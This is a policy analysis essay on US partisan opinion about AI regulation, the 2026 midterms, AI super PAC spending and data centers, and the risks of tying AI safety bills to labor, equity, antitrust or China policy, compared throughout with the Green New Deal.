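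Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it didn't change significantly among moderates in either party. On the Green New Deal, conservative Republicans had moved the most. In both cases, people with strong views probably noticed party cues first.

The biggest change in a single year came between 2024 and 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office with technology executives among his allies. A Democrat who distrusts Trump may have become more worried about AI without learning anything new about it. Trust in regulators follows a similar pattern. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans but 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to the Pew Research Center. If many people are reacting to the president, the gap could narrow or reverse under a Democrat.

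Democrats' views on AI and jobs have also changed. In 2024, 58% of Democrats expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 70% of Republicans. By 2026, 75% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans did.

### How the gap depends on the question

Other pollsters have asked about particular harms and policies. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on AP-NORC interviews with 2,140 adults on September 24–28. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers its October poll with The Washington Post and Ipsos on how risky people thought the growth of AI would be. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens between February 17 and March 20, and ScienceBlog gives the party figures for its question on regulation. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead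 of innovation* (2026) is based on interviews with 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18. The figures on data centers come from an August survey of 1,000 adults, which the researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation | Fox News | 83% | 77% | 6 |
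| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | Pew Research Center | 75% | 68% | 7 |
| High risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI | ABC News | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC News | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Worried about losing own job or hours to AI (employed people) | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
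| Government has done too little to regulate AI | ScienceBlog | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Oppose data centers in own community | Talking Points Memo | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| High risk of more economic inequality | ABC News | 66% | 36% | 30 |

All of these gaps are much smaller than the 49-point gap on climate worry in 2017 or the roughly 48-point gap on the Green New Deal in April 2019. On six of the nine questions, most Republicans were on the worried side. Few Republicans and only a minority of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction.

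The 24-point partisan gap on AI regulation is close to the 28-point gap on the Green New Deal in December 2018, before the campaign against it. The Green New Deal gap reached 48 points four months later, which makes the current gap on AI regulation less reassuring.

The smallest gaps between the parties also come from questions that are easy to agree with. Few people would tell an interviewer that innovation matters more than protecting the public, and the question mentioned no drawbacks to protection. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports a similar result, with 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanting guardrails. That survey came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, but its 5-point gap is close to the one Fox News found.

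People are more divided about what they would give up. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important government priority, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The parties differed little on either. But Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and to competing with countries like China, while Democrats gave more weight to the environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. A limit on the pace of AI development would raise these questions.

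In a September survey of 2,051 adults, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. CBS found that opinions didn't closely follow party. Because many people hold both views, a campaign that opposes a slowdown by talking about China could win over many who now say they favor one.

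Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about Trump's handling of AI than about AI safety. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from September 15–16, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation in AI, while 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy. The question about Trump measures loyalty to him as much as opinion on AI. Even so, fewer than half of Republicans approved, and 42% weren't sure.

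Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job.

### Republicans for and against binding rules

The clearest vote on AI in Congress so far came during the debate over the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the law that repealed many of the clean energy credits. House Republicans had included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

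Senators agreed less than the vote suggests. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, distinguishes a "tech right" of investors and White House officials such as David Sacks from populists such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. In his account, the tech right stopped fighting for the moratorium once the proposal had drawn so much attention that it was likely to fail. After that, Republican senators had little reason to vote for it. They could also reject the moratorium without rejecting Trump's tax cuts, because they voted on it separately. House Republicans who wanted to keep the energy credits never got a separate vote on them.

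Besides opposing the moratorium, Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, that would require federal testing of the most advanced AI systems before their release. Leicht doubts that such bills show how populists would govern, because senators who oppose their own administration can propose things they'll never have to carry out. He also suggests that Sacks criticized AI safety advocates more often than he criticized people worried about jobs or children because the Republican Party had no "AI safety senators," so attacking the advocates offended nobody Trump needed.

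The administration has kept resisting binding rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax," according to ABC News, and argues that slowing down would help China. On September 29, 2026, he and six technology companies announced an accord under which the companies would accept internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported, so a company that ignored it would break no law. Both sides could claim something from it, because Trump acknowledged that the companies needed some supervision but left them to arrange it themselves.

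Republicans outside Washington have been more willing to regulate AI. New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, passed the state Senate 58–1 in June 2025. Republicans held about a third of the seats, so most of them must have voted for it. Byron Donalds, a close Trump ally, endorsed state AI rules while running for governor of Florida, even though a group that opposed such rules had spent over $2 million on advertisements for him. Still, Democrats wrote the best-known state AI laws, in New York, California and Colorado.

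### Democrats, industry and the left

Some Democrats see AI mainly as a question of jobs and corporate power. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said after the midterms that the new majority must protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires." Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to plant new forests, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

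Other Democrats are closer to the industry. Rouhandeh (2026) reports in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that Ritchie Torres of New York was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million in support from groups that favor rapid AI development. Jimmy Panetta of California, who got nearly $600,000 from one of these groups, said he had concerns about AI but wanted federal law to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness."

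Democrats who support AI safety aren't necessarily on the party's left. In a House primary in North Carolina, a safety-funded super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee defeat Nida Allam, a progressive challenger. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and wants federal standards for transparency and accountability. Progressives who would be natural partners in a broad campaign on AI have therefore already seen safety money spent against one of their own.

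### Where the AI money went

Two networks of super PACs spent most of the money, and both depend on people or companies that profit from AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

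Public First reports spending more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker with a lower combined figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The totals probably differ because the tracker leaves out some of the networks' spending, such as money for state races.

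Each network set up one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead Public First. But spending has begun to split along party lines. Rouhandeh reports that by late October, groups that favor rapid development had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. AI-skeptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. A Republican who likes the idea of AI testing may see the AI-skeptic groups as opponents because of that spending alone.

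Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races and Public First's won 10 of 17, though two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. These records are weak evidence of what voters wanted, because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. The Intercept found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

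Leading the Future and Public First had their most expensive fight in June, in the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The race may have deterred other legislators from writing AI laws, but it angered safety advocates and many OpenAI employees. Brockman then backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

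Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the authors of major AI laws in California and Colorado, both won House seats with Public First's help.

### Data centers in the midterms

The main AI issue in the November 2026 midterms was data centers, which house the computers used to train and run AI models. Voters chose to restrict them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Voters still put the economy, gas prices and corruption ahead of data centers.

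In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, Annie Andrews beat the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline." Leading the Future's allies had spent $4.8 million on Graham. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who once wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development," announced a halt to new data center permits before the election but still lost.

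Survey researchers reported in Talking Points Memo that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and background. This doesn't prove that data centers changed votes. Democratic candidates had spent months criticizing data centers, so some people may have turned against them because they already liked the candidate. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans also opposed having a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

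A campaign could also win on data centers without making AI safer. When the researchers asked people why they opposed data centers, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the companies behind it. A data center that paid for its own power and used little water would address most of the specific complaints, but a company could still use it to train a dangerous model.

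Climate groups have eagerly taken up AI data centers as an issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Climate Power commissioned or promoted an exit poll giving Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. Climate Power's president, Lori Lodes, said the issue had "defined affordability for folks." The group wants Democrats to keep campaigning on energy, so it had reason to publicize the poll. But the alliance is real and already links AI to climate policy in voters' minds, whether or not AI safety advocates want it to.

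Republican politicians saw the Green New Deal in 2019 as a chance to divide Democrats, but they may now see their own position on AI as a liability. After the midterms, the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that her party's message on AI had "turned off voters" and that talk of beating China had failed where it was most needed. That gives Republicans a reason to support regulation, or at least to distance themselves from the industry. Trump, however, responded to the defeat by threatening to penalize US companies that build data centers overseas.

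### Bills that already join AI safety to other causes

The closest counterpart to the Green New Deal is a moratorium on building large AI data centers, proposed in March 2026 by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who also sponsored the Green New Deal resolution, and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. It would last until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, protect workers and share the gains from AI, and keep data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. The proposal joins these causes more tightly than the 2019 resolution joined its own, because construction couldn't resume until Congress had dealt with all of them.

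Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is bipartisan and has a much narrower remedy. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy and bar companies from deploying advanced systems that haven't gone through it. The harms to be assessed include loss of human control over AI and damage to competition and labor markets, but the bill contains no job program or antitrust rule. A senator could therefore support it out of concern for workers without accepting any particular policy on wages or monopolies.

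Other proposals are narrower. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. On October 29, House progressives introduced a resolution opposing a bailout of AI companies if their investments fail. The resolution concerns corporate power but not safety. The permitting law of December 2026 covers data centers' power costs but has no AI safety rules.

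A safety bill would ordinarily need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out the 60-vote requirement and advised supporters of regulation to build "a broad coalition." His network's donors would benefit if that took a long time. The new Democratic majorities can investigate AI companies on their own, but they will need Republican votes to pass any law.

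## What joining AI safety to labor, equity or antitrust would risk

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if every Democratic senator votes for an AI safety bill, it will need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Supporters of AI safety laws disagree about whether an alliance with unions, civil rights groups or opponents of monopoly would make those Republican votes easier or harder to get.

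### The argument for a single cause

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* criticizes AI safety advocates who comment publicly on housing, immigration and the Middle East. It compares them to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit Earth in 2035 but keeps posting about zoning reform between television appearances. People might wonder how seriously she takes the asteroid. The essay accepts that the movement needs politics, because licensing rules and treaties are political, but calls the rest "hobby politics" that makes the movement less credible to people who disagree. It recommends that safety organizations take no positions on other issues, that people with public roles keep their other causes private, and that the movement recruit champions in both parties.

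These rules are easier to apply to immigration than to labor or antitrust. The essayist considers preventing the disempowerment of humanity one of the movement's central aims. Someone who expects a few AI companies to replace most workers and gain enormous power could reasonably see labor law or antitrust as part of that aim, so people who accept the rules could still disagree about what belongs in an AI bill.

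The essayist's main evidence is climate change. Campaigners used sympathetic images such as polar bears, but industries threatened by carbon taxes spent decades portraying climate policy as a left-wing cause. Activists then joined so many other causes that skeptical Republicans came to see climate policy as part of a package they disliked. The point about industry fits the record better than the point about activists. Republicans had turned against even the narrow cap-and-trade bill, so a movement that kept to climate would probably still have met strong opposition.

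But environmental groups made that opposition easier. They began to take liberal positions on many unrelated issues and endorse mostly Democrats, which left them fewer possible allies, since more people agree with them about pollution than about both pollution and abortion. They may also have given up on Republicans too early. As late as 1995, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate skepticism, so the others might still have been open to persuasion. Badly designed proposals also helped opponents. The energy tax Democrats proposed in 1993 had exemptions for favored industries, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did not meet conditions the Senate had set unanimously a few months earlier.

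### The argument for allies

A movement that stays focused on its own issue can be too small to influence policy. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple hundred people, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins with groups that have power of their own. He expects Congress to legislate on AI and thinks the organized groups that take part will decide what goes into the law.

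Those groups mostly care about jobs, children, surveillance and data centers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomized trial in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction motivated people least, scoring 14 out of 100. American voters may respond differently, and people who say they would act may not do so. Even if the result holds, it mainly helps campaigners choose which harms to mention first. They could talk about jobs and still ask for a bill that only requires safety testing, although unions that helped pass it would presumably want something in return.

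Some people on the left think AI safety advocates have already harmed their own cause by avoiding the left. One critic of the "second cause" essay argues that advocates who distrusted the left trusted business too much, so many went to work at AI companies that then raced each other. The essayist replies that much of the left considers AI a scam. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* cites the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls AI "just a word guessing program." People who believe this have little reason to support tests for loss of control. But unions that fear mass layoffs assume AI works, so they should be easier partners. The progressive organizer Catherine Bracy wants the left to define the politics of AI, but concedes in *The Critics are Right* that the left needs to "get our story straight."

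### Who would control the alliance

Anton Leicht, who opposes building a mass movement for AI safety, worries that more popular causes would take it over. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he points out that the public can't observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so supporters would have no obvious victories to keep them interested. The right policies also change as the technology does. A movement formed around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would now have an unworkable demand, and he doubts that a mass movement could switch demands as easily as a small group of specialists could.

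The data center moratorium proposed by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez gives this worry some support. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition behind such proposals. Sanders talked about existential risk at length when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Her June statement on the House version, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), opens with government surveillance, deepfakes and data centers. In August, her chief of staff told Axios that she was leading the House bill, but he declined to comment on Sanders's idea of halting AI technology itself (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

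The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would let construction of AI data centers resume once Congress passed legislation ensuring "the safety and prosperity of the American people" and expressly ended the moratorium, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The bill doesn't define "safe." Congress could later offer strong protection for workers and electricity customers but only a weak rule on testing. Unions and environmental groups might accept that offer, and safety advocates would then lose both the moratorium and most of their allies.

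On the other hand, Sanders has brought extinction risk to an audience that researchers in Berkeley could not reach. A reader who replied to Transformer thinks Sanders can do this because nobody suspects him of promoting the industry, and because he also takes up environmental complaints that many safety advocates consider unimportant. The same reader says progressives will distrust Anthropic for a long time because safety money helped defeat Nida Allam. If so, safety advocates may have less influence in a left-wing coalition than one would expect from the enemies they share with it.

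### More popular and more divided

People often confuse a bill's total support, the gap in support between the parties, and its support among Republicans. Suppose the two parties have equal numbers of voters, and 70% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans initially support a bill on AI testing. Its sponsors are considering two additions.

| Version | Democrats | Republicans | All voters | Partisan gap |
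|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 70% | 60% | 65% | 10 points |
| With a mildly divisive addition | 80% | 55% | 67.5% | 25 points |
| With a very divisive addition | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points |

The mildly divisive addition makes the bill both more popular and more partisan. The very divisive one lowers total support by 5 points to 60%, which still seems like a comfortable majority.

Suppose each of the 44 Republican senators will vote yes only if more than half of the Republicans in their state support the bill. Assume this support is spread evenly across their states, from 10 points below the party's national average to 10 points above it. If the bill covers testing alone, support ranges from 50% to 70%, so practically all 44 would vote yes. With the mildly divisive addition, the range is 45% to 65%, and three-quarters of them, or 33, would still vote yes. With the very divisive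 addition, the range is 30% to 50%, and the bill would get no Republican votes, even though most Americans want it.

So when a bill needs 60 votes, its sponsors should watch Republican support more closely than total support or the gap between the parties. A 25-point gap does no immediate harm if most Republicans still favor the bill. It could do harm later, because politicians have a reason to campaign against a bill that is visibly more popular with the other party, and 55% support among Republicans isn't far above half.

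The sponsors might choose differently elsewhere. A state ballot measure needs only a majority of all voters, so the mildly divisive version would be the best of the three. In a state legislature that Democrats control, enthusiasm among Democrats may matter most, and Lau and colleagues report that the party won full control of six more states in November. Budget reconciliation would avoid the 60-vote rule in the US Senate, but a testing requirement would probably violate the rules of reconciliation, and Trump could veto the bill anyway.

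Real senators also answer to donors, primary voters and the president. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed," and the bill died in the senate. The bill had no labor or antitrust program, though it included protections for whistleblowers and children. Fiefia's voters don't seem to have minded it, since in June he unseated a sitting Republican senator with 69.5% of the primary vote.

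### Labor

Unions would bring members, lobbyists and local branches in every state. In April 2026 the leaders of many of the largest unions joined Sanders to demand a say in how companies introduce AI. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous," according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Majorities in both parties expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so a labor message doesn't have to start out partisan.

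An alliance with labor may become partisan. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects Democrats to campaign against AI over job losses while Republicans defend economic growth and new blue-collar jobs. Populist Republicans are the most likely exception. A reader of Transformer argues that mass unemployment frightens the populist right as much as the left, if campaigners describe it in conservative terms, such as losing the chance to get ahead through hard work. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, Leicht thinks AI agents entering the labor market could threaten the coalition behind the tech right. An alliance with unions could therefore gain some Republicans and lose others, depending on whether its demands resemble Josh Hawley's or Bernie Sanders's.

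Labor and safety advocates also want to regulate different activities. A union may want employers to negotiate before they replace staff with AI, while safety advocates want limits on how companies develop the most powerful systems. If a law prevented insurers and film studios from replacing their workers with AI, an AI company could still train a more dangerous model and use it in its own laboratories. Leicht warns that keeping advanced models inside companies can look like a safety victory but make things worse. A strict testing law, meanwhile, would not protect jobs at the insurer, and a model that passed every test might replace even more people.

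Workplace limits could still slow development indirectly by reducing what companies earn from AI. But unions don't necessarily want less AI. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act*, Sanders isn't trying to protect every job, and starts from the view that AI can't benefit only the richest people. If workers received a share of AI profits, they would gain from the industry growing faster, and a pause would cost them money. A moratorium would immediately reduce the income of building trades workers who construct data centers. The energy unions had a similar reason to oppose the Green New Deal.

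Labor allies could also make compromise harder. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and increased funding for the government's testing center. In exchange, it would have overridden many state AI laws, as the industry had long wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran ads against Trahan. In *The Flood*, Leicht complains that the ads attacked the loss of state laws and ignored what the draft would do for safety.

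He attributes this to the alliance that safety groups had joined to defend state AI laws. Most of its members, such as unions and child safety groups, would never give up those laws in exchange for narrow rules on the most advanced AI. He fears that safety's champions will end up acting "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat."

The safety groups may have had good reasons to hold out. In 2025 the same broad alliance helped defeat the moratorium on state laws, which would have been a serious loss for AI safety. Waiting also seems to have improved the terms. Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own rules on audits and incident reporting, but Broadband Breakfast reports that an explanation Trahan published in November would let more protective state laws stand. That offer comes from one sponsor, though, and may not get enough Republican votes to pass.

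### Equity

Equity measures in AI policy include rules against discrimination by automated systems and help for groups that AI has harmed. They could attract civil rights organizations and people the AI safety movement has mostly failed to reach. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that he doubts solutions designed without people like him will benefit him. A 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety, especially in technical roles.

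The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez data center moratorium bill already links AI safety to other causes. Congress would have to defend civil rights before construction could resume, according to Axios (*Sanders and AOC unveil data center moratorium bill*, 2026). Engadget reports that the bill also treats privacy and public health as part of safety (*Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction*).

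Equity is the most likely of the three bundles to lose Republican votes. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which required agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It described diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI. A Republican senator who added equity rules to a safety bill would be opposing a campaign the president started. Economic inequality already divides the parties more than other worries about AI do, and adding social justice measures to climate policies reduced support for them in Marshall and colleagues' experiment.

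Equity's aims conflict with AI safety's less than labor's do. The same auditors can test models for discrimination and for dangerous capabilities, and a company that has to open its models to one kind of test will find it harder to refuse the other. But if Congress gave one federal office the job of testing models both for racial bias and for help with biological weapons, an administration that wanted to end the bias tests might close the office or replace its staff, and the weapons tests would suffer too. The weapons tests would be more likely to survive in a separate office with its own budget.

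Advocates may also be able to help some of the same people with rules that apply to everyone. Women are the main victims of sexual deepfakes, for example, and a ban on making such images without consent would protect them without mentioning equity. This approach would not satisfy civil rights groups that want specific protection against biased hiring software, so the movement would gain fewer new allies.

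### Antitrust

Opposition to monopoly attracts support from both the left and the populist right. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes a principle headed "No AI Monopolies" and a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it would be safe. Its signers include Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Joining AI safety to antitrust would probably lose the support of business-friendly members of both parties and donors from the largest technology companies, but it might widen the partisan gap less than joining it to equity would.

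Safety advocates and antitrust advocates also both worry about concentrated power. McCoy describes the underlying problem as unaccountable billionaires and executives trying to gather an incredible amount of power in their companies. If one company controlled the most capable systems, the public would depend heavily on that company's judgment, and the company might be able to resist regulators.

However, more competitors could make a race more dangerous. Suppose the leading company is eight months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend three months testing a new model. It can run the tests and still be five months ahead. Then suppose a court orders it to license its methods, which puts four rivals one month behind. If the leader spends three months on testing and the others don't, it would fall two months behind them. Its executives would feel more pressure to skip the tests, and regulators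 would have five advanced developers to inspect instead of one.

This conflict is much smaller if the law already requires every company to run the tests, because a rival couldn't gain three months by skipping them. Its size also depends on which antitrust measure Congress chooses. Blocking a merger of two AI companies preserves an existing competitor, while forcing a leader to share its technology creates new ones. A coalition could reasonably agree to pass binding safety rules first and break up companies later, though antitrust advocates may not want to wait.

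Antitrust law could also make it harder for AI companies to slow down together. In the US, the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the largest AI companies agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court might well find that they had illegally limited output, even if their motive was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court rejected the defense that competition itself was dangerous.

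Congress could avoid this problem by ordering all companies to slow down, since obeying a law isn't a private agreement. It could also exempt approved safety agreements, much as the Defense Production Act gives companies a defense for some voluntary agreements that the government supervises. But an exemption would let the most powerful companies coordinate, which antitrust advocates usually try to prevent. They would fear that the companies would use safety meetings to divide markets or exclude smaller rivals.

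The declaration's signers didn't have to settle any of this, because they endorsed principles rather than a law. One of them, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before becoming policy. The sponsors of the 2019 Green New Deal resolution also postponed their hardest choices, which is partly why unions turned against them.

### Rivalry with China

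Conservative causes deserve the same test. The obvious one is competition with China, which could attract Republicans who care about national security and wouldn't repel many Democrats. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes limits on chip exports as one of the most likely areas for a bipartisan law in the next Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says Congress might act before the new members arrive.

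Export controls can help AI safety because limiting Chinese developers' access to advanced chips may give American companies a longer lead and more time for testing. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez put broad export controls in their moratorium bill for a different reason, to stop AI development from moving to countries with weaker rules. Transformer calls the controls a stopgap at best and notes that the two didn't discuss how to reach an international treaty.

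Companies may use a longer lead over China to build more powerful systems instead of testing the ones they have. A campaign that promotes export controls as a way to beat China also strengthens the best-known argument against slowing down. The more often safety advocates tell people that the race is vital, the harder it will be to persuade them to accept a pause or a treaty with China. A bill that joins AI safety to competition with China could therefore win 70 votes in the Senate and still reduce the chance of getting the rules that safety advocates most want.

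Protecting children is probably a safer cause to share with conservatives. In the poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 73% of 1,004 likely voters wanted children protected from manipulative AI. That figure comes from campaigners, but the National Law Review also gives children's online safety good odds in Congress. The risk here is that legislators pass a law about chatbots and teenagers, tell voters they have dealt with AI, and lose interest in testing the most advanced models.

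### Where the climate analogy is weak

Climate change deeply divided the parties before the Green New Deal, while AI still divides them much less. The Green New Deal's sponsors could argue that they would never have won Republican votes anyway. AI safety advocates can't assume that, so they might lose more support by joining AI safety to a divisive program.

Voters who haven't yet divided by party over AI may also be easier to unite. A Republican who worries about jobs and distrusts technology companies may not think of AI regulation as a Democratic idea. One reader of the "second cause" essay expects the main divide over AI to be between nationalists and people who favor international cooperation. The parties' disagreement over coordinating AI rules with other countries gives this some support. If that became the main divide, a bill on domestic testing might keep support from both parties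 even with a labor clause, while a treaty could be partisan with nothing added.

AI safety is also more closely connected to labor and antitrust than decarbonization was to health care, because the same few companies build the systems that might replace workers, gather power and escape human control. Many people who wanted climate action never understood what health insurance had to do with it, but even skeptics of a safety bill with a labor clause may see why its sponsors combined the two. This should reduce complaints that such a bill is a random collection of progressive wishes, but it doesn't remove the conflicts between the parts.

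Time may matter even more. Supporters of the Green New Deal hoped that people would rely on its benefits and then defend them, but that takes many years, and the most dangerous AI systems may arrive sooner. If they arrive in 2028, a testing law passed in 2027 with a few Republican votes would be far more useful than a better one passed in 2031, and it would matter less whether a later Congress repealed it. Trump remains president until January 2029, so advocates who want a federal law before then will need either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. If dangerous systems are decades away, slowly building a mass coalition looks better.

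A sudden event could also change opinion on AI faster than anything has changed opinion on climate. *The current AI strategic landscape* suggests that mass job losses are the event most likely to break up existing political loyalties. Such losses would help advocates who had already allied with unions. But Leicht argues in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that after a large cyberattack or biological attack involving AI, national security officials would turn to advisers they already trusted, and might avoid anyone with a reputation for left-wing opposition to technology.

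### Cooperating without a bundle

Since nobody knows which event will come first, Leicht recommends that AI safety advocates split into organizations with different allies. One group could work with unions on job losses while another worked with conservatives on crime and security. They would disagree in public, and a scandal at one would do less damage to the others. He notes that climate groups with a distinct focus suffered less from Extinction Rebellion's disruptive protests than general climate groups did.

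This only works if outsiders believe the groups are separate. Many safety organizations depend on the same few donors, and opponents could easily publish a chart of the grants. Leicht admits that pretending to disagree would fail, and hopes that employees who become rich when AI companies go public will fund a wider range of groups. Some of these employees already disagree about how to make AI safe, so the groups they fund might differ too. But their money would still come from the AI industry, which would make it harder for those groups to win the trust of unions and left-wing campaigns.

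The separate groups would not have to coordinate much. *The current AI strategic landscape* proposes "supportive non-coordination," in which people on the left and right work on AI safety in their own ways without pretending to share each other's politics. Joint events can go badly when the partners expect more than that. One participant in a British protest by Pause AI and a left-leaning group, Pull the Plug, wrote afterward that it felt like "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing," according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

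Allies can also support each other's bills without making either bill depend on the other. Safety groups could support a union's bill on workplace AI, and the union could support a testing bill. Republicans who disliked the workplace rules could still vote for the testing bill. But whichever side gets its law first may lose interest in helping the other, so the arrangement requires a trust in each other that safety advocates and progressives currently lack.

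Some labor protections belong in a safety bill anyway. Employees of AI companies are often the first to learn of a dangerous result, and Fiefia's bill in Utah would have let whistleblowers sue. Unions generally favor such clauses, which cost the government little and make the reporting rules work better. Democrats did something similar when they attached a wage rule to the clean energy tax credits. But whistleblower protection is a small benefit and wouldn't mobilize thousands of people worried about losing their jobs.

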